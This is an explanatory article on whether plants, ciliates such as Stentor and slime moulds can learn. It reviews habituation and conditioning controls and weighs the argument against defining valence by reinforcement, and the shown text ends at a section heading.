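# Claimed conditioning in plants and single-celled organisms, and what it means for defining valence by reinforcement

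## Kinds of learning and the evidence each requires

Plants, slime moulds and single-celled organisms have no neurons, yet for more than a century some experimenters have reported that a few of them learn. On the reinforcement definition of valence, a pleasant state is simply one that strengthens behaviour through learning, and an unpleasant state is one that weakens it. If the reports are right, this definition implies that the organisms that learn find some things good or bad.

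Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, argue that even if plants learned the way Pavlov's dogs did, this would have no bearing on plant consciousness, because that kind of learning does not require consciousness. They instead treat an advanced capacity to learn from rewards and punishments as the mark of emotional feeling.

### The organisms

The best-known claims concern six organisms. The garden pea is a flowering plant whose seedlings grow towards light (phototropism). *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets when touched. *Paramecium* is a ciliate, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs, or cilia, that cover it, and it feeds on bacteria. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped ciliate that attaches itself to a surface and bends away or contracts when disturbed. *Amoeba proteus* is a single cell that crawls by pushing out parts of its body. *Physarum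 polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends its feeding stage as one very large cell with many nuclei, spread over a surface as a network of tubes.

These organisms are hard to test for learning. A rat can press a lever hundreds of times in a session, whereas a pea seedling responds by growing, which takes hours and is irreversible. A *Mimosa* leaf needs about 15 minutes to recover after it closes. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, consider this delay an obstacle because an association forms only when the time between a response and its consequence is very short.

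### Four kinds of learning

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) start by defining learning broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. They concede that this definition includes too much, such as maturation and passing shifts in motivation. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier exclude changes due to development, fatigue, sensory adaptation or daily rhythms. These exclusions matter for plants because a growing plant's behaviour changes from hour to hour and week to week regardless of what experimenters do. Experimenters also cannot observe learning directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and the strength of that inference depends on which other explanations they have ruled out.

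Habituation, the simplest kind of learning, is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to fatigue or sensory adaptation. For example, a dog that moves to a house on a main road lifts its head at every lorry at first, but stops after some days. Researchers usually check for fatigue by testing whether a different stimulus still brings out the response.

In sensitisation, by contrast, a strong stimulus makes an organism more responsive in general. After a firework goes off, for example, a dog may jump whenever a door closes for the rest of the evening, although it has learned no link between fireworks and doors. Psychologists class habituation and sensitisation together as non-associative learning, because one stimulus is enough to produce either.

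Pavlovian conditioning, also called classical conditioning, needs two stimuli and a relation between them. For example, a dog salivates at the creak of the cupboard that holds its food. The food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), which produces the response without training. The creak is the conditioned stimulus (CS), an initially neutral sound that came to produce salivation because food followed it.

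Sensitisation and Pavlovian conditioning can look the same, since in each case the animal responds to something it used to ignore, but only conditioning depends on how two stimuli were related. A dog sensitised by a firework would jump at the door no matter when in the evening the firework had gone off, while a conditioned dog salivates at the creak only because creaks and food went together. Rescorla (1967) described this requirement as contingency in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*. The unconditioned stimulus (US) has to depend on the conditioned stimulus (CS), and researchers do not count a change as true conditioning if it would have happened without that dependence.

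Conditioning requires more than two stimuli sometimes occurring together. In a later experiment, reported in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla gave animals shocks that were as likely without a tone as during it, and they did not learn to fear the tone. When he kept the probability of shock during the tone the same but gave no shocks at other times, they did. The tone sometimes came with a shock in both conditions, but the animals could use it to predict when a shock was likely only in the second.

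In instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A dog scratches at the back door because scratching has got someone to open it in the past. In a Pavlovian experiment, the food comes whether or not the dog responds. Textbooks often treat "instrumental" and "operant" as synonyms, but Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, would reserve "operant" for arbitrary acts such as pressing a lever, which no animal performs in the required way without training.

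Some procedures involve both Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning. In signalled avoidance, a light comes on and a shock follows unless the organism responds in time. The first few trials are Pavlovian because the organism has not yet responded, so the shock always follows the light. Once it responds in time, its behaviour prevents the shock, and the procedure becomes partly instrumental.

### Two meanings of "reinforcement"

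The word "reinforcement" means different things in these literatures. In Pavlovian work, reinforcing a trial means following the CS with the US. In instrumental work, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. A McGraw Hill psychology glossary defines it the second way, and defines punishment as a consequence that makes behaviour less likely.

Pavlovian reinforcement and reinforcement of a response usually occur together, which makes the difference easy to miss. When Pavlov's dog salivates at a signal and then gets food, the food has followed both the signal and the salivation. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of reinforcement. The psychologist Sheffield signalled food to dogs but cancelled it on any trial in which the dog salivated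 at the signal. Salivating therefore never earned food and often prevented it. If consequences had controlled salivation, it should have died out. It developed anyway, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating over the course of 800 such trials. Food still followed the signal on trials without salivation, and this Pavlovian reinforcement was enough to produce the response without rewarding it.

One dog is weak evidence, but pigeons have behaved similarly. Williams and Williams lit a key for six seconds and then gave grain, unless the bird had pecked the key. All ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck, and nine of them kept pecking. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that a later study with a slightly different procedure found much less persistence, and they suggest that individual birds differ in how strongly the light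 itself attracts them. The later study casts doubt on how long birds keep pecking when pecking prevents the grain. It casts less doubt on the claim that pairing can start a response without any reward for it, because in an earlier experiment 68 of 70 pigeons pecked a lit key that merely signalled grain, and a bird's first peck cannot be due to grain that followed a previous one.

Pavlovian conditioning of a pea would therefore show reinforcement in one sense, but it would leave open whether any consequence strengthens anything the pea does.

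### What a conditioning claim has to rule out

Abramson and Levin wrote their guide for laboratories that study unfamiliar organisms, including ones that bioengineers have assembled from living cells, and much of it applies to plants and ciliates. They advise using several comparison groups at once: one that receives only the conditioned stimulus, one that receives only the unconditioned stimulus, one that receives neither, and one that receives both but never together.

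**A neutral CS.** Suppose an experimenter trains seedlings with a breeze that signals light, but untrained seedlings already tend to grow into the wind. The trained seedlings will appear to have learned to grow into the wind even if they are only following an innate preference. A group that receives the breeze alone shows whether that preference exists. A stronger design uses two stimuli, pairs only one of them with the US, and later swaps their roles. If the response moves with the pairing, an innate preference for one stimulus cannot explain it.

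Sometimes no neutral stimulus is available. A light touch already makes a *Mimosa* leaflet close a little, so an experimenter who follows light touches with hard ones is training an existing response. Psychologists call this alpha conditioning. Abramson and Levin accept it as associative learning if an unpaired group does not show the same increase in response, but Abramson and Chicas-Mosier report an argument that it is instrumental conditioning.

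The unconditioned stimulus (US) has to produce its response consistently until the end of training. Otherwise, a failure to condition may only mean that the US stopped working, and an apparent success may be ordinary variation in the response. Abramson and Levin suggest measuring this first with a habituation experiment. If an organism takes 40 presentations of a light to reach ten consecutive failures to respond, the light will serve as a US for about 30 trials.

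Negative results also need care because an animal that can learn may fail to do so in a particular apparatus. Stingless bees restrained in tubes did not learn to extend their mouthparts to a signal, but they learned quickly in small bottles where they could reach the stimuli through a screen. Crabs pressed levers poorly when clamped but well when enclosed in a box.

An **unpaired control** group receives as many presentations of the CS and the US as the trained group, but separately. It is the main safeguard against sensitisation and against pseudoconditioning, in which mere exposure to the US changes how an organism responds to the CS. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* describes mice that learned to expect a shock after a tone and then heard the tone together with a noise. They darted at the noise, although no shock had ever followed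 it. The darting was strongest at the start and then declined, whereas it should have increased if the noise had been acquiring its effect from the tone during the test. Without this kind of comparison, the darting could have been mistaken for a learned response.

For the unpaired group, ten paired trials become twenty separate ones, ten with the CS and ten with the US, so Abramson and Levin halve the interval between trials. If paired trials come ten minutes apart, the unpaired stimuli come five minutes apart, and both groups receive the CS at about the same rate.

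If the US never comes near the CS, the unpaired group may learn that the CS means safety. *Associative Learning of Stimuli Paired and Unpaired With Reinforcement* reports this in rats, which startled less in the presence of a stimulus after unpaired training with punishment. Part of the difference between paired and unpaired groups may then come from a reduced response in the unpaired group. The alternative is a truly random control, in which the two stimuli occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. After such training, the rats startled equally with and without the stimulus. But accidental pairings can sometimes teach an association, which seems a particular worry when training is short.

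The same logic applies to instrumental claims, with a response in place of the CS. An animal that runs faster and faster down an alley with food at the end may have learned that running leads to food, or it may be trying to escape from the alley. Abramson and Levin recommend a comparison group that finds food in different places, sometimes at the end and sometimes along the way. If that group speeds up just as much, the food at the end does not explain the increase in speed.

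The experimenter tests with **the CS alone** because, if the US is present, the organism may simply be responding to it, as it did before training. But traces of the US may remain after it is withdrawn. Where a wire has carried bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, some bacteria may stay in the water after the experimenter has cleaned the wire, and the *Paramecium* may gather because of this food. Gershman and colleagues recount a long argument over this possibility.

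An unpaired control does not always rule out a response to food residue. If training puts food exactly where the CS appears, residue collects at that spot for the paired group but perhaps nowhere in particular for the unpaired group. Testing in a clean dish is safer. Traces left in an apparatus can affect how animals behave in it. Before training flatworms for *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) let about 20 other worms crawl through the trough for twenty minutes, because earlier work had found that slime improved performance.

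**Blind scoring.** The person who judges whether a response occurred should not know which group the organism belongs to. Otherwise their expectations can influence how they score doubtful cases, which may be common when movements are small, slow or irregular. Kelso and colleagues had two people score the same recordings for body contractions while a light was on. The scorers agreed on 92% of trials, but on nearly all of those trials both had marked no response. Where at least one saw a contraction, they agreed only 22% of the time. This disagreement does not in itself show bias, but it leaves a lot of room for it.

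The same experiment shows that a long record of published conditioning results does not guarantee that they will replicate. Flatworms have brains of 10,000 neurons or more, and over fifty papers between 1959 and 1971 reported conditioning them. Kelso and colleagues recreated one of the better-controlled procedures, giving 12 worms light and shock together and another 12 the same stimuli separately. A 1967 study had found about 1.4 more responses to the light with each block of training, but Kelso and colleagues found no increase. They also found no learning in a second procedure, which they analyzed with automated video. They cannot explain why their results differ from the older ones, and they do not conclude that flatworms are unable to learn.

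## Defining valence by reinforcement, and the argument against it

Psychologists have long used learning to measure pleasantness. A rat cannot report whether sugar tastes good, but an experimenter can count how often it presses a lever that delivers sugar. Most of the scientists whose work suggests that the pleasantness of the taste simply is this effect on behaviour did not make that claim themselves.

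### Where the definition comes from

The idea goes back to *Animal Intelligence* (1911), in which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the Law of Effect. According to this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

To use this law, Thorndike needed a way to tell what satisfies an animal. He called a state satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach or keep it, and annoying if the animal commonly avoids or abandons it. He thought only observation could show which states satisfy or annoy an animal. Usefulness is a poor guide, since overeating and drunkenness satisfy people.

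Thorndike defined satisfaction by what an animal seeks and keeps, which is a behavioural definition but not the reinforcement definition. He then claimed, as a separate matter of fact, that satisfaction strengthens responses. He thought a five-day-old chick with only the moderate satisfaction of other chicks' company would learn far faster than an earthworm in its ideal conditions of dark, damp and cool, because equally satisfying states have more power over behaviour in some species than in others. If satisfaction were defined as the power to strengthen behaviour, that comparison would make no sense, and the Law of Effect would reduce to the trivial claim that whatever strengthens a response strengthens it.

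Thorndike already considered organisms without neurons. He suggested that in most animals the satisfying states are those that favour the life of the neurons. For animals with no distinct neurons, he substituted whatever system connects situations to responses. He believed researchers had found the ability to learn in starfish and "perhaps in the protozoa", the group that then included ciliates and amoebae.

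Four decades later, the psychologist James Olds came across a much more dramatic case of reward when he gave a rat brief electric shocks through a wire in its brain as it wandered about an open space. He noticed that it kept going back to wherever it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). The title of Olds and Milner's 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, uses the behavioural term and doesn't mention pleasure.

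*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats stepped on a pedal that sent current to their brains for up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay under the only opening they could look out of, and about five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, they stepped on it 200 or more times in the first hour. With punishing current, they stepped on it only two or three times in the whole procedure. Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes to sample the midbrain and forebrain. Current at 36 of them made rats come back for more, and current at 11 made rats avoid it.

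The small box might have made the rats press the pedal compulsively, so Olds also put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats running for brain stimulation took more than 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth. They had not yet received any current that day, so they must have remembered where it was. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. They tolerated far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food did for food.

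Olds used these results to argue against the leading theory of the time, which held that a reward is only the easing of a drive such as hunger or pain. That theory implied that strong input to the brain should punish, but at most of the points where it had an effect, it rewarded. He thought the results pointed to a physical basis for the older, hedonistic view that pleasure pulls behaviour forward while pain pushes it. But he measured pressing, running and endurance. He counted current as rewarding when the rat did more of what produced it, and he did not offer this as a definition of pleasure.

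Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who named the field of affective neuroscience, took the rewarding and punishing effects of electrical brain stimulation as evidence that animals feel something. Current in certain deep brain regions sets off whole emotional displays in animals, such as rage or fear. Animals will also learn to turn such current on or off, and people who receive it in comparable regions often report a matching emotion. Panksepp thought the feeling helps to explain this learning, so he cannot have meant that the feeling consists in the learning.

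Edmund Rolls, a British neuroscientist, has proposed the current theory closest to the reinforcement definition. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. The sound of a bus bearing down on someone produces fear, and the end of a pain produces relief. Losing a reward produces anger if something can be done about it and sadness if nothing can.

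Rolls's theory has two attractions that the reinforcement definition shares. First, it suggests what different pleasant states have in common. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each with its own emotional state. Ice cream and a friendly touch, for example, produce very different sensations. If both are pleasant, something must unite them, and a good candidate is that animals will work for both. Second, the theory explains why such states evolved. Genes that set an animal's goals, but leave it to find the movements that reach them, let it cope with surroundings its ancestors never met.

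Rolls's definition still differs from the reinforcement definition. For Rolls, a stimulus reinforces behaviour, and the emotion is the state that the stimulus produces. The reinforcement definition instead identifies a state's pleasantness with that state's own power to strengthen behaviour. Rolls also limits his definition to goal-directed behaviour. If a rat that has eaten its fill of a food does nothing to get more the next time it has the chance, the food's value was controlling its actions. After long training, a rat may keep responding out of habit even when it is full, and Rolls thinks such habits involve little emotion.

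*Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000), an early reply to Rolls, rejects the whole approach. It accuses his preliminary definitions of behaviourist prejudice because reinforcement and causation are too limited a set of concepts to define emotion. This objection applies whether or not plants can learn.

### Four readings

"Valence is reinforcement" can mean at least four different things. A state is valenced if:

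- (a) it can serve as a US;
- (b) it changes the frequency of behaviour that produces it;
- (c) it acts as an internal teaching signal that adjusts future behaviour;
- (d) it does (b) for arbitrary actions, not only fixed responses.

An experiment on learning may support one of these and leave the others open. The table shows what evidence of each kind of learning would establish on its own.

| Kind of learning | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
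|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitisation | No | No | No | No |
| Pavlovian conditioning | Yes | No | Only with evidence about the mechanism | No |
| Instrumental conditioning of a fixed response | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Instrumental conditioning of arbitrary actions | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |

**Habituation and sensitisation.** A ciliate that stops contracting at repeated taps has not learned that contracting has good or bad results, because the taps keep coming whatever it does and signal nothing else. Reading (c) is only interesting if the teaching signal registers how something turned out and adjusts whatever led to it or predicted it. A very loose version of (c) might include habituation, since each tap leaves some trace in the cell that weakens the next response, but it would also include any other stimulus with a lasting effect on behaviour,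 such as an injury that leaves an animal with a limp. Sensitisation fails to meet the stricter version for the same reason as habituation.

**Pavlovian conditioning.** Reading (a) needs a little tightening before anything can meet it in an interesting way. By definition a US produces its response without training, so on a careless reading every reflex would involve a valenced state, and any seedling that bends towards a window would be enjoying the light. The reading should require that the state can teach, so that pairing it with a CS gives the CS a new effect. (Strictly, the US is a stimulus, and the candidate for valence is the state that the stimulus produces in the organism.)

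Even in this stricter form, (a) has little to do with good and bad. A puff of air makes a person blink, and after a tone has been paired with the puff enough times, the tone alone will make them blink too. The puff may be mildly unpleasant, but we can explain the blink without knowing whether it is.

Pavlovian conditioning does not establish (b), because the unconditioned stimulus arrives whatever the organism does. The food in Sheffield's experiment would no doubt have rewarded his dogs for pressing a lever, but experimenters know that from other experiments, in which dogs had to do something to get food. Nobody has comparable knowledge about peas, so a conditioned seedling would leave (b) open.

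Rolls rejects (a) as an account of emotion. In his view, a bell can become linked directly to salivation, with no goal in between and so no need for an emotional state. He adds that damage to the amygdala, long studied through conditioned fear, may impair some conditioned responses in people while leaving most of their emotional behaviour and feelings almost unchanged. This is reasonable evidence that conditioned responses and emotions can be separated in humans. Pavlovian learning is still relevant to emotion, because Rolls's own theory begins with a stage in which the sight of food becomes associated with its taste. He regards that stage as emotional because the animal can then use the association to choose what to do.

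A further argument could take a Pavlovian result as far as (c). The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard formula for this kind of learning, gives the change in a stimulus's associative strength on one trial as

ΔV = αβ(λ − V),

where V is how strongly all the stimuli present already predict the US, λ is the most that the US can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. The difference λ − V is a prediction error. It is large when the US comes as a surprise and close to zero when the organism fully expects it. An organism that learned in this way would contain something very like a teaching signal.

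A conditioned response alone does not show that the formula applies, since a simpler mechanism that strengthens a link whenever two events coincide could produce the same response. Experimenters can distinguish the two with a procedure called blocking. They train one CS until it predicts the US well, then present it together with a second CS and follow both with the US. If the formula applies, V is already close to λ, so the organism should learn little about the second CS, whereas with a pure coincidence mechanism it would learn about it as usual.

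Reading (c) has its own problem even where such signals exist. According to Rolls, the dopamine system sends an error signal to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. This signal trains habits, which he thinks run with very little emotion. If he is right, a teaching signal can be effective but have little to do with how the animal feels at the time, so (c) does not follow from his theory and may conflict with it.

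**Instrumental conditioning** is the kind of learning that (b) describes, provided that the change lasts. Some bacteria swim straight for longer when the concentration of food around them is rising. Swimming towards food thus produces a state that prolongs the swimming, and (b), taken literally, would count that state as pleasant. But the bacterium responds the same way every time and learns nothing. The definition refers to strengthening behaviour *through learning*, so (b) should count only changes that carry over to later occasions. With that restriction, instrumental conditioning probably also involves (c), because something in the organism must register the outcome and alter whatever produced the response.

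Reading (d) is the most demanding of the four and the closest to what Rolls requires of rewards. He does not count a stimulus as a reward if the organism reaches it by a fixed response, which he calls a taxis, or a tropism if the organism only turns. His examples are a plant bending towards light and the single-celled *Euglena* swimming towards it. An experimenter can show that an action is arbitrary by training it in both directions. If a rat can learn both to raise its tail for food and to lower it for food, then no built-in link between food and tail explains either movement.

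A comparable test in a ciliate would use one reward to train some cells to turn left and others to turn right. A seedling that reliably grows towards light would not pass unless it could also learn to grow away from light to get more of it.

Behaviour that looks clever may still be fixed. Mallatt and colleagues describe social amoebae and human cancer cells that found their way through mazes to the source of an attractant. The cells broke down the attractant around them and followed the resulting gradient, which extended ahead of them round the corners. Olds's rats also reached the end of a maze, but they got faster from day to day. The cells needed no memory of earlier runs, so their success is not evidence for (b) or (d).

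The term "goal-directed" is an unreliable guide for the same reason. Mallatt and colleagues take it from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who applied it to anything that moves towards a useful end point under an evolved programme, which includes a growing shoot. Rolls reserves the term for actions that stop when the outcome loses its value, so watching a shoot reach the light cannot establish that it is goal-directed in his sense.

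The four readings are therefore vulnerable to different results. Anything that meets (d) also meets (b), so a mindless organism that learned arbitrary actions would count against both. Evidence that an organism without neurons changed one fixed response because of its consequences would count against (b) but not (d). Pavlovian conditioning would count against only (a), which none of Thorndike, Olds and Rolls held.

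### The argument in premises

The argument against the definition is a reductio. It is a liberalism objection, meaning an objection that a definition includes too much.

1. For a state to be pleasant or unpleasant just is for it to strengthen or weaken behaviour through learning.
2. Some neuronless organism has a state that strengthens or weakens its behaviour through learning.
3. That organism feels nothing.
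4. Therefore premise 1 is false.

Premise 1 is a conceptual claim about what pleasantness is, and the critic assumes it only to refute it. Premise 2 is experimental and depends on the controls and replications behind particular results. Premise 3 is a judgement about minds. No learning experiment measures whether a pea feels anything, so people who accept the premise rely on a theory of consciousness, on what is known about brains, or on how odd the alternative seems.

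The argument also depends on an unstated assumption. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the organism has a pleasant or unpleasant state. Premise 3 rules that out only if an organism feels every pleasant or unpleasant state it has. Some defenders of the definition will reject this assumption, though most people would readily grant it, because in ordinary speech a pleasant state that nobody feels sounds like a contradiction.

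A critic can easily switch readings partway through the argument. They might state the definition using reading (b), on which a pleasant state strengthens the behaviour that brings it about, and then support premise 2 with an experiment in which a CS acquired a new effect. The experimenter may correctly say that the US "reinforced" the CS, but only in the Pavlovian sense. The argument is then invalid because its two premises are about different properties. To repair it, the critic has to attack reading (a) instead or find evidence of instrumental learning.

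Premises 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true if pleasant states are always felt, but a valid reductio does not establish which premise is false. A critic who is more certain that peas feel nothing than of any theory of pleasure will drop the definition. Someone who finds the experiments weak can drop premise 2 and keep the other two for now. Someone confident in both the definition and the experiments could conclude that some plants have feelings. The argument therefore persuades only people who are more certain of premise 3 than of premise 1.

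### What kind of claim the argument can refute

The reductio works only against a constitutive claim, which is a claim about what a property is. Suppose a doctor holds that a high temperature usually means an infection. A patient with heatstroke, who has a high temperature but no infection, does not refute that generalisation. The same patient would refute the claim that having an infection *just is* having a high temperature.

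A merely possible patient would have been enough, because a claim about what an infection is has to hold in every possible case. Likewise, a critic of the reinforcement definition strictly needs only a coherent description of an organism that learns without feeling, not a real one. Real cases are still useful, because a defender can always deny that an imagined organism of this kind is possible. Peas exist, so the dispute about them is only over whether they learn and whether they feel.

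Panksepp's claim is about evidence, so the argument does little to weaken it. If animals with brains mostly work for what feels good to them, then a rat working for brain stimulation is some evidence that the stimulation feels good, even if a ciliate can learn without feeling anything. A mindless learner would show that this evidence is fallible and give researchers reason to be careful in extending the inference to organisms very unlike rats.

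Mallatt and colleagues also treat operant learning only as a sign of emotional feeling, and do not claim that feeling consists in it. They require an advanced capacity, so a plant that showed simple Pavlovian conditioning would not be a counterexample.

The word "valence" also has two meanings. Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Mallatt and colleagues call the simplest emotional feelings "feelings of good or bad", and they count an organism as conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, however faint. Functional valence is only a role in behaviour, such as making an organism repeat what it did. Pain researchers similarly distinguish nociception, the unconscious detection of injury, from pain. An injured animal can detect damage and pull away before it feels pain, or without feeling any.

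The defender can use this distinction to answer the argument. If the definition concerns only functional valence, premises 1 and 2 imply that some organism without neurons has functionally good or bad states, and premise 3 does not contradict this. The defender can accept that a slime mould has functional valence, just as they accept that it has a metabolism. The critic would then have to show that the definition was about felt valence from the start.

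Rolls has largely taken this position about emotion. He says that a punisher, to train habits, need only make the responses before it less likely, and need not feel like anything. He also thinks that the emotional states behind goal-directed actions may be unconscious. He adds a separate condition for feelings. Some animals can make plans with several steps, and when a plan fails they must work out which step was wrong. Rolls proposes that this takes thoughts about one's own thoughts, arranged by something like grammar, and that it feels like something to have such thoughts. Emotional states would be felt when the system that produces these thoughts processes them.

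Rolls presents the proposal as a hypothesis supported only by its plausibility. Critics use plants to argue that the definition of emotion is too broad, but this theory of feeling may be too narrow. *Emotion, representation, and consciousness* objects that the theory's earlier form confined feeling to humans, and Rolls still considers it unclear how far other primates can plan in this way. The theory might therefore exclude dogs, even though the definition of emotion might include an unusually capable ciliate.

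Rolls's accounts of emotion and feeling do not depend on each other, so someone could keep the first and replace the second with a less demanding one. But anyone who defends the definition by limiting it to functional valence will need some account of feeling to draw conclusions about suffering. Evidence that a crab learns to avoid electric shocks would show that the shocks are functionally bad for it, but not whether they hurt.

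## Habituation in ciliates, slime moulds and Mimosa

Habituation is the best-supported kind of learning in organisms without neurons, but it has the least bearing on defining valence by reinforcement. It still matters because an organism that kept no trace of past stimuli could not learn from paired stimuli or from the consequences of its behaviour either.

### Telling habituation from fatigue

A response can also decline because muscles tire, or because sense organs become less sensitive after heavy stimulation, which is sensory adaptation. Researchers were slow to separate these causes from habituation. *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies in healthy people, notes that some fields called such a decline "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue". It credits Thompson and Spencer (1966) with the first list of features that distinguish habituation. Rankin and colleagues revised the list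 in 2009. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current list of ten features in full. Five of them matter most for cells and plants.

| Test | Result expected from habituation |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | The response returns, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus |
| Stimulus specificity | The organism still responds to a different stimulus |
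| Dishabituation | After a different stimulus, the original one produces a response again |
| Frequency effects | More frequent stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and then a faster recovery |
| Faster relearning | After recovery, a second series of stimuli produces a faster or deeper decline |

Spontaneous recovery rules out little except lasting damage, because tired muscles also recover with rest. Specificity is better evidence against fatigue if both stimuli trigger the same movement, because a muscle too tired to respond to one should be too tired to respond to the other. It is weaker evidence against sensory adaptation, because the second stimulus may act on a different receptor.

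Specificity is easily confused with dishabituation. Suppose a snail has stopped withdrawing when someone taps its shell. If it still withdraws from a puff of air, its habituation is specific to taps. If it then withdraws at the next tap too, the puff has dishabituated it. Dishabituation is hard to explain by tired muscles or adapted receptors, since extra stimulation should not restore either.

In the frequency test, fatigue can explain why a response declines faster under rapid stimulation, because rapid stimulation should also tire a muscle quickly. But a habituated animal also recovers faster after rapid stimulation, whereas a muscle that has worked harder should take longer to recover.

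To control for sensory adaptation, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier recommend leaving enough time between stimuli for the senses to recover. If that is impractical, the experimenter can test the organism some time after training ends.

### Stentor and the tapping experiments

A *Stentor* filters its food from the water. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball within milliseconds and takes tens of seconds to stretch out again. It cannot feed while contracted, so contracting at every harmless ripple would reduce its feeding time.

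In 1969, D. C. Wood reported that *Stentor* cells contract less and less often in response to repeated taps. Taps a minute apart produced a faster decline than taps two or three minutes apart. After a rest, the cells responded about as often as they had at first, but their responses declined more quickly during a second series of taps.

Wood also found that the decline depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how often the cell had contracted. If the contracting machinery were tiring, the number of contractions should have mattered. In 1973 he tested whether the habituation was specific to taps and reported that cells habituated to them still contracted in response to light.

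Faster relearning was the hardest of these results to interpret. A cell may recover only partly during an hour's rest, and a cell that is still partly habituated will habituate fully sooner, even if it learns no faster. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 preprint by a team at Harvard University, tried to separate partial recovery from faster learning. A piston tapped the dish from below 60 times, with one, two or three minutes between taps. The cells then rested for one, two, three or five hours before another 60 taps. The team scored 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations of tap interval and rest period, for a total of 144,000 responses.

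A typical cell, tapped once a minute, needed 11 taps to fall to half its initial rate of response. After an hour's rest, it had recovered to only about 70% of its original responsiveness, but it took 36% fewer taps to fall by half from that lower starting point. Cells varied a lot, and some needed more taps the second time.

The team then plotted how fast each cell's responses were declining against how likely the cell was to respond at that moment. Partial recovery alone would have made the second series retrace the lower part of the first curve, but the two curves differed in all 12 combinations. Two cells could be equally likely to respond to the next tap while their responses declined at different rates, depending on what had happened to them hours earlier. A cell must carry some record of the first series besides its current responsiveness.

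The evidence on frequency is less clear. Cells needed about 11, 12 and 13 taps to reach the halfway point at intervals of one, two and three minutes, so faster tapping shortened the time to habituate but barely changed the number of taps needed. Cells also recovered more after faster tapping, which fatigue has trouble explaining. After an hour's rest, they regained 70% of their initial response if tapped every minute, 47% if tapped every two minutes and 33% if tapped every three. But the groups also differed in how long their training lasted, because 60 taps take three times as long at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals.

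The journal eLife has published the preprint with two reviews, and the team has not yet revised it. One reviewer, whose own laboratory had also observed faster relearning, had suspected that partial recovery explained it and found the new analysis convincing. This reviewer asked why the second curve looked abnormal in the condition with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest. The team attributed this to the shape of the curve fitted by its statistical model and promised to discuss it. The other reviewer thought readers would need more help following the reasoning about relearning. In reply, the team promised to make its claims about how the effect fades more tentative.

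The first reviewer's question about the abnormal curve matters because the curves are estimates. A cell either contracts or does not, and the team inferred the changing probability of contraction from these responses, using a model that assumes a smooth decline. According to the preprint, the data are too noisy for strong claims about the finer relationships between tap timing and curve shape.

### The proposed mechanism in Stentor

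Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, looked for the molecules involved in habituation. They treated cells with cycloheximide and puromycin, which interfere with protein production. The treated cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer. Such drugs impair learning in animals, and the team had expected *Stentor* to need new proteins too.

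A sick cell might also contract less for reasons unrelated to memory, and would then appear to habituate quickly. Reduced habituation is easier to interpret. The drug KN-93 made cells habituate more slowly and less completely, so they kept contracting, which a generally weakened cell would not be expected to do. Extra calcium in the water improved habituation.

The mechanism that Rajan and colleagues propose has several steps:

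1. A tap activates touch-sensitive receptors on the surface of the cell, and calcium flows in.
2. The calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII, which attaches phosphate groups to proteins that the cell already has.
3. These changes inactivate some of the receptors, so the next tap has less effect.
4. To forget, the cell has to make new proteins.

The last step would explain why blocking protein production prolonged the memory. The receptors are spread over the cell's surface, which fits the team's finding that daughter cells can inherit the habituation.

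Parts of this account remain uncertain. KN-93 blocks certain calcium channels as well as CaMKII, so its effect does not show which of the two matters. Rajan and colleagues describe their surveys of genes and proteins as exploratory, and the molecules they found as candidates. The University of California, San Francisco, where Wallace Marshall's laboratory did the work, announced that scientists can now explain how *Stentor* learns, but acknowledged in the same announcement that scientists are still trying to understand how it stores what it has learned.

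Wood, Marshall's laboratory and the Harvard team have independently found both habituation and faster relearning, although Marshall's laboratory helped the Harvard team with its cultures. The drug results come only from Marshall's laboratory.

### Slime moulds on a bitter bridge

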